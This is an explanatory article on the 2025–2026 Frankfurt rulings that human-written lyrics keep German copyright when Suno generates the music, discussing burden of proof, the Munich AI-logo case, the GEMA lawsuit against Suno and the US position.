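# The German ruling that human-written lyrics keep their copyright when Suno makes the music

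## The dispute and the two Frankfurt judgments

In 2025 a German lyricist went to court in Frankfurt over song lyrics that she said she had written herself. Her producer had then made the music with Suno, an AI tool that turns text instructions and lyrics into finished recordings with vocals. A performer had since released two versions of a song containing much of her text. The performer's side argued that the text came from a machine and had no copyright, but two courts rejected this. The Regional Court of Frankfurt (Landgericht Frankfurt am Main), the court of first instance, upheld a ban on the two versions on 17 December 2025 (case 2-06 O 401/25). The Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht Frankfurt am Main), which hears appeals, largely confirmed the ban on 1 October 2026 (case 11 U 2/26).

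German copyright covers only what people create, so anyone may copy a text that a machine wrote. Someone accused of copying therefore has a strong reason to argue that a machine wrote the original. In *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*, an analysis of the appeal judgment, the German lawyer Pfitzer (2026) writes that this argument could become a standard defence.

Some English-language accounts make the case look newer than it is because they appeared in March 2026, about three months after the Regional Court ruled. One of them, *German court says "It's AI" isn't enough to void copyright*, on the AI news site The Decoder, added that the decision was open to appeal. By then an appeal was almost certainly on file. The number 11 U 2/26 denotes the second appeal that the Higher Regional Court's eleventh civil senate registered in 2026, which points to the first days of January. The appeal judgment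 was also reported late. Schlinger (2026), in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander*, covered it for the trade magazine MusikWoche on 28 October, nearly four weeks after the ruling and shortly after the court had put its decision online.

### From the first draft to the ban

By her own account, the lyricist wrote the first draft of a text about her life story on 25 April 2025. She revised it the same day and gave it to her partner, who was also her producer and made the music with Suno. The song came out in July 2025 through DistroKid, a service that delivers independent musicians' recordings to streaming platforms. These dates come from Pfitzer. The appeal court later based its decision on the first draft, the rough version ("Rohversion").

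According to The Decoder, the lyricist kept working on the words after the handover, while the producer was generating the music. The law firm summary Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics* mentions minor adjustments during this phase, some by the lyricist and some "likely" by Suno. By July there were thus at least three versions of the text: the rough version, the revision made the same day and the words on the published recording. The appeal court left open how much of the change between the last two was made by Suno.

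According to another law firm's overview, Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026), the lyricist herself used the AI tool after writing the words, whereas in the other accounts the producer used it. The discrepancy matters little, because the appeal court relied on a draft that existed before anyone opened Suno.

The performer knew of the song before she released her own. The Decoder reported that she asked for the rights to the lyrics and was refused. About three months after the July release, which would be around October 2025, she released two versions of a song on Spotify and other platforms. Sources describe the overlap differently. Pfitzer writes that the versions contained substantial parts of the text, and Hogan Lovells reports that the lyricist alleged substantial word-for-word copying. Schlinger refers only to a passage.

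The performer admitted on the live-streaming platform Twitch that she was going on tour with a song that did not belong to her, according to The Decoder, which cites the ruling. On Instagram she promoted the track with the line "Come all in before the song gets banned."

The lyricist did not need either remark to get her ban. Under German law, a copyright owner can stop an infringement whether or not the infringer knew of it. Intent and carelessness matter when the owner seeks damages. The remarks are also poor evidence of who wrote the words, since a performer can wrongly believe that a song belongs to someone else. But they more or less rule out an accidental resemblance. Together with the refused request, they also fit poorly with the later defence that there had never been any rights to ask for.

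The lyricist applied for a preliminary injunction, a court ban issued in fast proceedings. The Regional Court granted it and then confirmed it in the judgment of 17 December, roughly two months after the performer's release. The defence had filed an expert opinion that attributed the lyrics to AI. On appeal, it also argued that the lyricist had given up her rights by accepting Suno's terms of use. Its fallback argument was that the borrowing was a lawful pastiche, a statutory exception for works in a recognisable creative dialogue with an earlier one. The Higher Regional Court rejected all three defences. The performer may not make the two songs available online or advertise them.

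### Whom the lyricist sued

Accounts differ on who the defendant was. The Decoder wrote that the Regional Court had confirmed the injunction against "the distribution company". Hogan Lovells, also summarising the December judgment, describes a defendant that acted as digital distributor under the performer's label and released the two versions in that role. In Pfitzer's account of the appeal, the ban applies to the performer, who lodged the appeal and was joined in the proceedings by a third party on her side. Morgan Lewis and Schlinger refer to defendants in the plural without identifying them.

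These descriptions fit several arrangements. The lyricist may have sued the performer and the distributor together, with only the performer appealing and the distributor backing her. Or the performer may run the label herself, and then "the artist" and "the distribution company" could be two names for much the same party.

The German wording may have added to the confusion. German courts remove the parties' names before they publish a judgment. The usual term for a female defendant in injunction proceedings, "Verfügungsbeklagte", is also used for a company, because the common German words for a company are feminine. Readers of the anonymised text have to work out from the context whether it means a singer or her distributor. Pfitzer's word for the third party, "Dritte", is ambiguous in the same way.

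The confirmed order favours Pfitzer's version, at least for the appeal, because it obliges the defendant to give information about third parties such as labels and distribution partners, which is more natural to demand of an artist than of a distributor. This does not show who the defendants were in December, and the published accounts leave that unresolved. The defendant's identity makes little difference to the copyright question, since putting lyrics online without permission infringes the lyricist's rights whoever does it, but it matters to a distributor that wants to know whether the ban binds it directly.

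### A ban in fast proceedings

A copied song collects streams from its first day, but an ordinary copyright suit can easily take more than a year. German law therefore lets a court issue a preliminary injunction ("einstweilige Verfügung") before a full trial or without one. The applicant has to show that the matter is urgent and that her claim is more likely than not valid. She may support the claim with an affidavit ("eidesstattliche Versicherung"), a written statement to the court that is a crime if false. The main proceedings can follow, an ordinary lawsuit in which the court takes evidence in full, and Pfitzer points out that they require stricter proof.

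The Regional Court dealt with the case twice because of how German preliminary injunctions work. A court can issue one without an oral hearing, but if the other side objects, the same court hears both parties and then confirms or lifts the injunction in a judgment. In its judgment of 17 December, the Regional Court confirmed the injunction after such an objection.

An applicant who uses the fast route must compensate the other side for any losses the order caused if it turns out to have been unjustified from the start. A lyricist whose affidavit was false would therefore face a claim for damages as well as a criminal charge. The defendant can also ask the court to set the applicant a deadline for filing the main lawsuit. If she misses it, the court lifts the order at the defendant's request.

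### How the two courts relate

Germany's civil courts have four levels: local courts, regional courts, higher regional courts and, at the top, the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe. The lyricist's case began in a regional court and went on appeal to a higher regional court, which reviews the judgment for errors of law and can, within limits, re-examine the facts. In an ordinary lawsuit, the losing party might then try to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice on a point of law. The code of civil procedure doesn't allow this for preliminary injunctions.

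The judgment of 1 October 2026 therefore ended the fast proceedings. In comments quoted by Schlinger, the lyricist's lawyer, Götz Schneider-Rothhaar, counts it among the final rulings, but it is final only in the sense that neither side can appeal again over the preliminary ban. A main lawsuit on the same facts remains possible, and a court in that lawsuit could hear witnesses, appoint its own expert and reach a different view of who wrote the words. The appeal judgment does not bind other German courts, though a ruling from this level usually carries weight with them. The Federal Court of Justice has not examined the reasoning and could do so only if a main lawsuit or somebody else's case reached it.

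### How Suno makes a song from lyrics

Suno can write both the words and the music of a song from a short description. Users who have their own lyrics paste them into one field, often with labels marking verses and chorus, and describe the style (genre, mood, instruments and kind of voice) in another. In both cases Suno returns a complete recording with singing, normally within minutes. Users who dislike the result can change the words or the style description and generate another.

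The lyricist's account matches the second way of working. According to Pfitzer, she says Suno only fitted her text to the music, by smoothing the pronunciation and adjusting stresses and vocal entries. Her lawyers, cited by Schlinger, say both parties agreed that Suno produced the music. Since a listener cannot tell from a recording whether the user supplied the words or asked the tool for them, it was then easy for the defence to suggest that a machine had written the lyrics too.

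None of the accounts lists Suno's maker as a party in Frankfurt. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued the company in a separate case in Munich. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the firm that represents the lyricist, reports that the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims on 31 July 2026. That case concerned the use of existing songs to train the tool and what the model had memorised of them. The Frankfurt courts instead had to decide whether a person had written the lyrics before Suno generated the song.

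### What German copyright protects

German copyright arises when a person creates a work, without registration or any official check of authorship. The lyricist therefore had no certificate to show the performer, and no one examined her authorship of the text until the two sides met in court.

The German Copyright Act covers texts and music, but its section 2 protects only personal intellectual creations. EU law has a closely related test, the "own intellectual creation", which requires a work to express a person's free, creative choices. German courts cannot give "work" a purely national meaning because it is an independent concept of EU law, as *Skating between human magic and machine*, a commentary on a Munich case about AI-made logos, notes from that court's reasoning.

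The test does not require literary merit, so awkward lines can pass if the choices in them are the writer's own. Copyright protects the wording and arrangement of a text but not its subject. The performer could have used her own words to sing about a life much like the lyricist's without infringing copyright.

In AG München (2026), a judgment dated 13 February 2026, the Munich Local Court applied the test to logos made with generative AI. The claimant had produced the logos and wanted another person to take them down. He argued that AI, however powerful, is a tool like any other, and that repeated rounds of revision were a strong sign of human creation. According to Morgan Lewis's summary, the court found that his prompts were detailed but the software had made the decisive creative decisions, so he had no copyright to enforce. The defence in Frankfurt wanted the lyrics to be denied copyright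 too.

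## Why the words are protected when the music is not

German copyright law treats at least three parts of a song on a streaming platform separately: the words, the composition (the melody with its harmony and rhythm) and the recording. Each has its own rules and often its own owner. A composer who sets a poem by Goethe to music owns the melody, while anyone may still use the words. In the lyricist's song, the words are protected and the music is not. Her lawyers, whom Schlinger cites, say that the music has no copyright because Suno produced it. They add that, in the court's view, the words keep their copyright even when someone adds unprotected or AI-made parts to them.

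### One song, several works

Section 2 of the Copyright Act, available in English as the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), lists seven kinds of work, with literary works and musical works as separate entries. Lyrics are literary works. Every work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and courts check this separately for each work, so a court can decide whether lyrics are protected without asking who composed the music.

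Under Section 7, the author is the creator of the work. German lawyers take this to mean a human being, so neither Suno nor the company behind it can be the author of a melody that the tool generates. The producer who operates the tool is the composer only if he created something in the music himself.

Under section 8, people who write a text together are joint authors if nobody can use one person's share without the other's. They hold one copyright and need each other's consent to publish or change the work. Section 9 covers authors who combine separate works, and the standard example is a song by a human lyricist and a human composer. The words and the melody can each be used alone, and each author keeps a separate copyright. But each can require the other to agree to a use of the song if good faith calls for it.

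Section 9 requires more than one author, and the lyricist's song seems to have only one. No composer can ask her to agree to a film licence or a cover version, and she doesn't need a composer's agreement for her own plans. If anything, the lack of copyright in the music leaves her freer than she would be with a human composer.

The accounts attribute the later changes to the lyricist and perhaps to Suno. Even if the producer had written some of the words, the lyricist could still have brought her claim. Under section 8, any joint author may act alone against an infringement, as long as she demands performance, such as the payment of damages, to all the joint authors.

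The Regional Court allowed the lyricist to stop the performer's entire song based on copyright in the lyrics alone, according to Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics (Regional Court Frankfurt)*. The performer could not stream the song without streaming its lyrics.

### What was creative about these lyrics

The appeal court looked for creativity in the rough version. Pfitzer reports that the court found the language terse, explicit and striking ("plakativ"), and held that it underlines the protagonist's development in an independent way.

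The court found the creative choice in telling this particular story in this particular style. Nobody can own the story of a person's development, or terse or explicit language as a style, which many popular songs use. But another writer with the same life could have chosen long, ornate sentences or left out the worst parts.

The court's reasoning on this point is short, at least as Pfitzer relates it. It did not need to be long, because German courts have traditionally set a low threshold for protecting texts and music. Lawyers call the works that only just clear it "kleine Münze", or small change. In 2011 the Munich Regional Court protected a single convoluted sentence by the comedian Karl Valentin about having wanted to do something but not having dared to be allowed. In 2017, however, the Bielefeld Regional Court refused to protect a Twitter joke that asked when sex, drugs and rock 'n'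 roll had turned into lactose intolerance, veganism and Helene Fischer, a German pop singer. The judges regarded it as everyday language.

EU law supports the same conclusion. In its 2009 Infopaq judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The Frankfurt appeal court applied the same idea to the lyrics. According to Pfitzer, it considered even a comparatively small part of a work enough for protection if that part expresses the author's creation.

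Lyrics with several verses leave far more room for choice than a single sentence. The performer's side would have been unlikely to win if it had accepted that the lyricist wrote the words and argued only that they were too banal for copyright. This helps explain why the defence focused on who or what had written them. The threshold for protection is low, but a text without a human author cannot meet it, however well written it is.

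### The Munich logo case

If AI had written the lyrics, the lyricist would have needed to show that they were still her own creation. The Munich Local Court considered when that is possible in its judgment on AI-made logos (case 142 C 9786/25). The facts and prompts come from the judgment, AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026).

The claimant had put three logos on his website. One showed a handshake between two people of different skin colour, with a ringing bell. Another showed an envelope in front of a building with columns, and the third showed a laptop with a law book floating in front of its screen. An acquaintance copied all three onto his own website and refused to take them down.

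The dispute looks slightly staged. The two men had already argued about whether AI products can have copyright when the claimant told the defendant about the logos and warned him that unauthorised use could lead to a lawsuit. The judge remarked that courts do not exist to write legal opinions for the parties, but heard the case because both men insisted they also had a real disagreement to settle.

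The claimant called the AI a tool and compared himself to a sculptor who chips away at a stone and checks after each step whether it matches the idea in his head. The defendant saw him as a customer who had placed an order, and argued that the software had chosen, combined and designed the elements in a way that neither the claimant nor its developers could predict in detail.

The court did not rule out copyright in AI output. A user can shape the result creatively through prompts or by changing the output afterwards. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so much that the whole can count as the user's own original creation. General instructions that leave the result open do not meet this test, even if the user gives many of them and each one changes the picture. Choosing one of several suggestions is not enough by itself. The court also dismissed the claimant's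 points about his paid premium version and the care he had put into his prompts, since copyright does not depend on money, time or diligence.

None of the logos qualified for copyright protection. For the laptop logo, the claimant had typed a two-line description asking for a simple but unusual logo for a website where people can read statutes. The court found no creative decision in that description.

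He had put more work into the envelope, testing a prompt of about 1,700 characters. Much of the prompt, however, described qualities that any client might ask for, such as a modern, minimal design. The more specific parts let the software choose among waves, motion lines, rays, concentric circles, pulsing forms or unfolding shapes. The prompt named one exact shade of navy blue but then allowed other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court compared it to a written commission for a human designer. The prompt also asked for "clear evidence of creative interpretation", which he may have written with a judge in mind. If so, it worked against him, because it asked the software to do the interpreting.

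The handshake logo came closest to the sculptor's way of working. The claimant asked for a logo for a job notification app, picked one of four results and revised it over several rounds. Some of his instructions corrected plain mistakes, such as fingers in the wrong skin colour. Others were more deliberate, such as his request to make the hand in the suit sleeve darker and the other hand lighter to represent diversity. The court accepted that this request was detailed, but saw only a slight influence on features the software had already shaped. Requests such as "make the bell look more artistic" left the artistic choices to the software.

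That last point is persuasive, but the assessment of the two hands is less so. Someone who decides that the person in the suit should have the darker skin has made a choice with a meaning, and that choice is visible in the picture. The court did not count it because it assessed the logo as a whole. The court also devised the "dominate" test itself. Under the EU case law it cites, the test is whether an object reflects the author's free and creative choices. Another court could reasonably require less, since a local court's judgment binds nobody outside the case.

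The logos did not qualify for copyright because the claimant could not show that the creative choices in them were his. Their plainness was not the reason, since the same handshake drawn by hand might well have had copyright.

His prompts also differed in kind from lyrics typed into Suno. He described the logos he wanted, and the software generated the designs. None of his sentences appear in them. A lyricist who pastes a finished text into Suno has already given it its form, and listeners hear her words in the song. A style description in Suno's other field, such as a sad ballad with piano and a low female voice, is much more like the logo prompts.

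### A dog under water and a remark about AI lyrics

On 2 April 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which ranks level with the Frankfurt appeal court, reached a similar conclusion about an AI image (case I-20 W 2/26). A photographer wanted to stop a man from using an AI image that closely resembled the photographer's picture of a dog trying to catch a ball under water. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026) summarises the decision.

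Unusually, the person accused of copying stood to gain if his AI image counted as a work. The lower court had treated it as a free adaptation, meaning a new work that differs enough from the original. The Higher Regional Court held that a free adaptation must itself be a work, and that the image was not one because the man had made too few free and creative decisions for it to reflect his personality. The photographer still lost, for reasons related to infringement.

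The Düsseldorf decision carries more weight than the Munich one because it came from a higher court, although it was made in preliminary injunction proceedings and the Munich judgment came from an ordinary lawsuit. Both courts ask how far a person's own choices show in the output. The Munich court also required those choices to dominate the whole, but nothing in Morgan Lewis's summary suggests that the Düsseldorf court did.

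The Frankfurt Regional Court addressed AI-written lyrics only in a remark in its December judgment. It said that if the lyricist had created the words with AI, there would have been a strong case for denying them copyright. Hogan Lovells calls this an obiter dictum, a passing comment that a court does not need for its decision. The court had already concluded that she wrote the words herself.

The remark is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot for a song about a difficult childhood and publishes the answer, but it is harder to apply to the way many people now write. A songwriter may ask for twenty rhymes and use one, or have a chatbot draft a verse and then rewrite every line. The published wording could still consist largely of the songwriter's own choices, so it might qualify for copyright under the Munich test. Pfitzer lists as one of the open questions whether, and from what point,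 a text has copyright if a person develops it through a series of prompts.

### Whether anyone may copy the tune

The same tests suggest that the music of the lyricist's song has no author. According to Hogan Lovells, the producer used Suno to generate the music from prompts. If those prompts described only a genre, a mood and a voice, they resemble the open-ended instructions in the logo case, and nobody made the creative choices that copyright in a melody requires. Another musician could then release the tune with new words, and neither the lyricist nor the producer could object on copyright grounds.

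The Frankfurt courts did not have to examine whether a person had composed any of the music, since the lyricist relied on her words and both sides accepted that Suno had produced the music. That agreement binds only the parties to the lawsuit. In a dispute with somebody else, the producer could still try to show that he had composed part of the melody, for example by singing it to the tool or writing a new bridge, and he would then own that part. Small changes would not be enough, because under section 3 of the Copyright Act an insubstantial adaptation of an unprotected musical work gets no copyright of its own. The legislature had folk music in mind, but the rule fits a lightly edited Suno tune equally well.

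Unfair competition law can stop an imitation that copyright allows, but only if the imitator does more than copy, for example by misleading customers about where a product comes from.

A stranger who copies a Suno tune takes a different risk, because the tune may belong to someone else. GEMA's lawsuit against Suno concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno did not dispute that it had trained its model on them. The Munich Regional Court found that the model had memorised the works, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. It held that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. The order in LG München I (2026) covers five of the musical works and the chorus of the sixth, with a fine of up to €250,000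 for each breach.

Those songs are famous, and an ordinary Suno track is much less likely to contain a recognisable piece of one. But the musician who copies the track cannot easily rule this out. If the melody comes from an existing song, its composer can demand that the musician stop, even if the musician honestly believed a machine had invented it. The lyricist and her producer would face the same demand over their own release.

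### The right in the recording

The recording is harder to judge than the tune, because the right in it does not depend on creativity. Section 85 of the Copyright Act gives the producer of an audio recording the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and put it online. The producer is the person or company, often a label, that organises the recording and bears the financial risk. The right rewards that effort, so even a recording of birdsong can qualify.

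The right in a recording also covers very short extracts. The producer Moses Pelham sampled about two seconds of rhythm from a track by the band Kraftwerk and spent more than two decades in court over it. *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice decided in his favour on 3 September 2026 because the sample was a permitted pastiche. He needed that exception because the right covered even those two seconds.

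It is disputed whether such a right can arise in an AI-generated recording. The case for it starts from the fact that the right does not require creativity. International treaties define a recording as a fixation of sounds, and the sounds need not come from a performance. Labels have long held rights in purely electronic music. A producer who pays for Suno, generates a dozen versions, chooses one and pays to distribute it has arguably organised a recording and taken a small financial risk.

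Opponents can answer that the risk is too small. German lawyers generally expect some minimum of organisational, technical and financial effort, and a subscription plus a few minutes of typing may fall below it. Suno's maker contributes most of the effort by building the model and paying for the computers, but it does not plan or choose any individual song. It is also doubtful whether anyone has "fixed" a sound, because Suno computes the audio file directly, whereas in a studio a sound exists first and someone then records it. The same objection could, however, be made to music that a composer programs entirely on a computer.

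AG München wrote one sentence on the subject, saying that neither copyright nor a related right is possible if software alone controls how a product comes about. The right in section 85 is a related right. But the court took the sentence from a legal commentary and did not mention recordings, since the case was about logos, so the sentence gives little support to either side. It also leaves room for a producer who steers the process, because software would then not be in sole control.

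The objections seem stronger when someone releases a Suno track unchanged. A producer who records a guitar or a human voice over the track has a right in at least that new recording, and a human singer also has a right as a performer. If Suno generated the vocals, there is no singer to hold a performer's right.

Whether section 85 applies matters to anyone who wants to reuse the recording itself. If it applies, other people may play the tune on other instruments but may not copy the file. If it does not, they may also copy the file after removing the vocals, since a copy that includes the vocals also copies the lyricist's words.

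### The position in the United States

American law would probably give the lyricist the same result. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress on copyright, addressed AI output in the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. But if people feed their own work into a tool and that work is still perceptible in the output, the office considers them authors of at least that portion.

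The Office illustrated this with a drawing by the artist Kris Kashtanova, who had sketched a face surrounded by flowers and used an AI tool to turn the sketch into a realistic image. The Office registered the human drawing as far as it remained visible and excluded the rest. Lyrics are an easier case because a listener can compare the sung words with the written draft line by line.

An earlier decision about the same artist is even closer to the facts of the Frankfurt case. Kashtanova had written a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and generated its pictures with AI. The Office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement of the book but refused it for the individual images, as Mills (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. The lyricist's song similarly combines human-written words with AI-generated music.

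The American statute has one category for musical works, "including any accompanying words", while the German Act has separate categories for words and music. This need not harm a lyricist, because the US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance requires applicants for registration to disclose AI-generated content that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. Someone in the lyricist's position would claim the words and leave out the music.

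The courts have since confirmed the rule that an author must be human. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his own AI system as the sole author of a picture. Mills reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The case offers little guidance on people who use AI as part of their work, because Thaler had told the Office that no human had contributed to the picture.

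Other applicants have claimed that they contributed to the work themselves, with mixed results. Jason Allen told the Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image with the tool Midjourney. The Office refused to register it in 2023 because he would not exclude the parts the tool had generated, and he sued in Colorado the following year. The claimant in Munich made a similar argument, and the number of prompts did not help there either. But in January 2025 the Office registered an image that its maker had assembled by repeatedly selecting areas of an AI picture and replacing them with new AI-generated pieces. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

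American law is clearer than German law about the recording. In the United States, a sound recording, like any other work, needs a human author to have copyright, and no separate right rewards only the effort of producing it. A recording made entirely by Suno therefore has no copyright there, except in any human-written words that can be heard in it.

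## Who has to prove that a person wrote the lyrics

Germany has no copyright register like the American one, so doubts about whether a person wrote a text usually come up only after someone has copied it. In this case, the lyricist knew how her text had come about, while the performer's side had only the finished words and could at best look for signs of AI in them. The rules on the burden of proof determine what each side has to contribute and who loses if the judges still cannot tell whether a person wrote the text.

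### What the claimant has to bring

In a German civil case, the claimant must state the facts her claim depends on and prove any that the other side disputes. Both Frankfurt courts started from this rule. Pfitzer reports that, under the appeal judgment, anyone who asserts copyright must state and prove that a human work exists. Hogan Lovells describes the Regional Court's starting point similarly.

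The lyricist therefore had to submit her text, say that she had written it and point to what was creative about it. In a 2011 case about playground climbing nets, the Federal Court of Justice explained that a claimant has to name the specific features that justify copyright, unless the judges can see them for themselves. Such features are hard to identify in a net, because its purpose determines much of its shape, but judges can usually find them in lyrics by reading the text.

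A claimant who leaves out a necessary fact loses before the court hears any evidence. If she states all the necessary facts and the other side does not dispute them, the court treats them as admitted. In most disputes over copied lyrics, probably nobody doubted that a human wrote the words, so the claimant did not have to prove it. In this case the performer's side disputed it, so the lyricist needed evidence.

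### Authorship and human origin

Section 10 of the Copyright Act makes part of the proof easier. A person named in the usual way as author on copies of a published work is presumed to be its author until someone proves otherwise. In a 2014 case about photographs used in online sales, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that this presumption can also apply to works on the internet. The lyricist was credited with the words when the song came out, so she had a basis for relying on the presumption.

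The presumption settles who the author is but, as most German lawyers read it, not whether there is a human work at all. If a friend claimed that the lyricist had taken the words from the friend's notebook, everyone would agree that a person had written them, and the friend would have to prove that he was that person. If a chatbot had produced the words, the text would have no author, and a name on the release could not create one, just as a name on the cover does not turn a list of phone numbers into a work.

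The wording and purpose of section 10 both support this reading. The rule presupposes that a work exists and only determines who its author is. It relies on credits because they are a fairly reliable sign of who wrote a song. People who put their names on other people's lyrics risk a protest from the real writer, but they don't run that risk if the text came from a chatbot.

An accusation of AI use is hard to classify because it denies both that the lyricist is the author and that there is a work at all. The classification affects who has to prove what. If the presumption also covered human origin, the performer's side would have had to prove that a machine wrote the text, and mere signs of AI would not have been enough. If it covers only the identity of the author, the lyricist still has to prove that a person wrote the text once the other side properly disputes it.

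The Regional Court's reasoning, as Hogan Lovells summarises it, mixes the presumption of authorship with the question of whether a work exists. The court found that the defence had disputed the presumption "in a qualified manner" by filing an expert opinion, and that the lyricist then had to explain herself. Strictly speaking, the opponent has to prove the contrary to defeat a statutory presumption, and even well-argued doubt is not enough. The court's approach makes more sense if it took the doubt to be about whether a work existed, which the lyricist had to prove anyway.

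If most lawyers read section 10 correctly, the presumption of authorship never covered whether a human wrote the work. Courts had assumed that a text with verses was written by a person, and the appeal court has now given up that assumption. Pfitzer's comment that the appeal judgment weakens the presumption for content that people often produce with AI may therefore overstate the change.

### When a machine could have written the text

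German courts can infer a fact from the typical course of events ("Anscheinsbeweis", or prima facie evidence). For example, a driver who runs into the car in front was probably following too closely or not paying attention. A few years ago, a judge could similarly have inferred that a person wrote a song's lyrics, because there was no other realistic way to produce them.

The appeal court no longer accepts this for every text. According to Pfitzer, it said that human origin is not highly probable in itself if an AI could also have produced the text, given the state of the technology. This presumably applies only to recent texts. If a songwriter can show that a lyric existed in 1995, nobody will suspect that a chatbot wrote it. The lyricist in this case wrote hers in April 2025, when chatbots could already produce song lyrics in seconds.

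Under the ruling, judges no longer assume that a person wrote such texts. They start without a view and need some evidence from the claimant before they can find in her favour. The court did not say that such texts are probably machine-made.

The Regional Court had described the exchange differently. According to Morgan Lewis, it held that if the defendants present specific indications of AI use, the claimant must describe the creative process in detail. The Decoder reports the same sequence. On this approach, a defendant who merely calls a text AI-generated does not trigger that duty, and the claimant can rely on her statement that she wrote it.

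The appeal court left open whether the other side must first present signs that AI wrote the lyrics. It did not need to decide, because the performer's side had filed an expert opinion that drew on the style of the lyrics and an AI detector, which was enough under either approach. In both courts, the lyricist therefore had to explain how she wrote the lyrics.

This difference could decide the next case. The code of civil procedure allows a party to plead ignorance of events that it neither took part in nor witnessed, and someone accused of copying lyrics has rarely seen them being written. If no concrete signs of AI authorship are required, the accused can just say that they don't know whether a person wrote the text, and every songwriter who sues over recent lyrics will have to describe in detail how they wrote them.

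The appeal court's remark about probability gives some support to that view. A fact that is not likely in itself needs proof like any other disputed fact, whether or not the opponent has a theory about it. But German courts disregard allegations that a party makes at random ("ins Blaue hinein", literally "into the blue"). A judge could treat an unexplained reference to AI as such an allegation, especially from someone who had earlier asked for the rights to the same text.

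Even if courts do require concrete signs, it seems that a defendant can meet that requirement with an unconvincing expert report. Both Frankfurt courts found the expert opinion sufficient to require a detailed answer from the lyricist, but insufficient to cast real doubt on her authorship.

### Describing how the text arose

According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the December judgment, the lyricist had to explain in detail why the signs in the expert opinion were misleading and how she had created this particular text. If she had used an AI system, she would also have had to say which elements came from human creativity.

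Proving that one did not use a piece of software is very difficult. The duty to describe the creative process avoids some of that difficulty, because the writer has to say what they did, and the other side can test that account. The lyricist said that she wrote the first draft, revised it and gave it to her partner on a single day in April 2025. If the defence had found a message showing that he received the text in March, or that she was asking him for a text in May, it would have undermined her account.

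A vague answer would have been risky. If a claimant says only that she wrote the song at home over a few evenings, the court may find that she has not met the duty and treat human authorship as unproven. She can then lose even though the other side's signs are weak, because the other side only had to present enough to require an answer from her.

If a writer used AI for some of the words, the claimant must also show which part the writer contributed and that it is large enough for copyright. The lyricist did not have to do this for the rough version, because the court accepted that nobody used Suno until that version was finished. Her lawyer told Schlinger that human creation in AI-assisted music productions is protected "as far as recognisable".

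A complete account of how a work was made can also defeat the claim. The man who sued in Munich over AI-made logos could show the court all his prompts, but their content counted against him, so better records would hardly have helped. According to the judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2026), the Bavarian state's online collection of laws and judgments, human influence on the output has to be objectively and clearly identifiable. He lost and had to pay the costs.

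Either party can face the difficulty of showing a human contribution, depending on who relies on the AI-assisted product. In the Düsseldorf case about the dog under water, the party accused of copying faced it.

### What satisfied the courts

The lyricist relied mainly on affidavits. The Regional Court allowed her to use one to show that she had written the lyrics without AI, and The Decoder reports that the court found it credible. According to Morgan Lewis, the court also considered the overall circumstances. On appeal, the judges found that affidavits from the lyricist and her producer were each internally consistent, according to Pfitzer.

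The producer was a useful witness because he had received the text before there was any music, and could confirm when he got it and what it looked like. Whether he could say more depends on how much of the writing he saw, since verses copied from a chatbot into a message would look the same to him as verses the sender had written. He was also the lyricist's partner and had made the song with her, so he was not neutral.

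The appeal court found further support for the affidavits in the lyricist's credit for the words on release and in her statement that she had also been named to GEMA as the lyricist. Pfitzer mentions no confirmation from GEMA.

Neither fact is strong evidence against the use of AI. The people who release a song through a distribution service supply its credits, and a royalty society depends largely on what its members report. Someone who wanted to pass off a chatbot's text as her own would fill in the same forms. The credit mainly shows that the lyricist presented herself as the writer before the performer's versions came out, so she did not invent the role for the lawsuit. If a person wrote the words, this is good evidence that she was that person, but it is weaker evidence that a person wrote them at all.

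The lyricist had published nothing before the song, but the appeal court considered this irrelevant because a first work can have copyright too. Copyright depends on the text and how it came about, and the author needs no qualifications or earlier success.

The court was right to ignore the missing catalogue, even though it could be a clue that AI wrote the lyrics. Music generators have made it easy for people with no experience to release songs, so a newcomer's lyrics may be somewhat more likely to come from a machine than those of someone who has written for decades. An older catalogue would also have let the court compare styles. But a beginner cannot produce one, and plenty of experienced writers use AI. If courts counted inexperience against a claimant, they would require the most evidence from the people who have the least. An established writer will still find it easier to convince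 a judge.

### More likely than not, or near certainty

Because these were fast proceedings, this evidence only had to show that the claim was more likely true than not, a standard German lawyers call "Glaubhaftmachung" (making a claim credible).

In main proceedings, section 286 of the code of civil procedure requires judges to reach full conviction. The best-known description of this standard comes from the Federal Court of Justice's 1970 decision rejecting the appeal of Anna Anderson, who claimed to be Anastasia, the youngest daughter of the last Russian tsar. The court explained that judges need a degree of certainty that is usable in practical life and silences doubts without ruling them out completely.

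If German judges thought it 70 percent likely that a person had written the lyrics, the lyricist would get her preliminary injunction but lose the main lawsuit, which requires much stronger proof. The figure is only a rough illustration, because judges there do not work with percentages.

Fast proceedings and main lawsuits also allow different evidence. In fast proceedings, the parties may use whatever the court can examine on the spot, including affidavits, and the judges do not adjourn for months to wait for an expert. In a main lawsuit, the lyricist's own affidavit would not prove a disputed fact. She could name the producer as a witness, and the performer's lawyers could question him about what he saw her write. The judges could also listen to her in person, but formally examining a party who bears the burden of proof normally requires the opponent's consent or some existing evidence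 in that party's favour.

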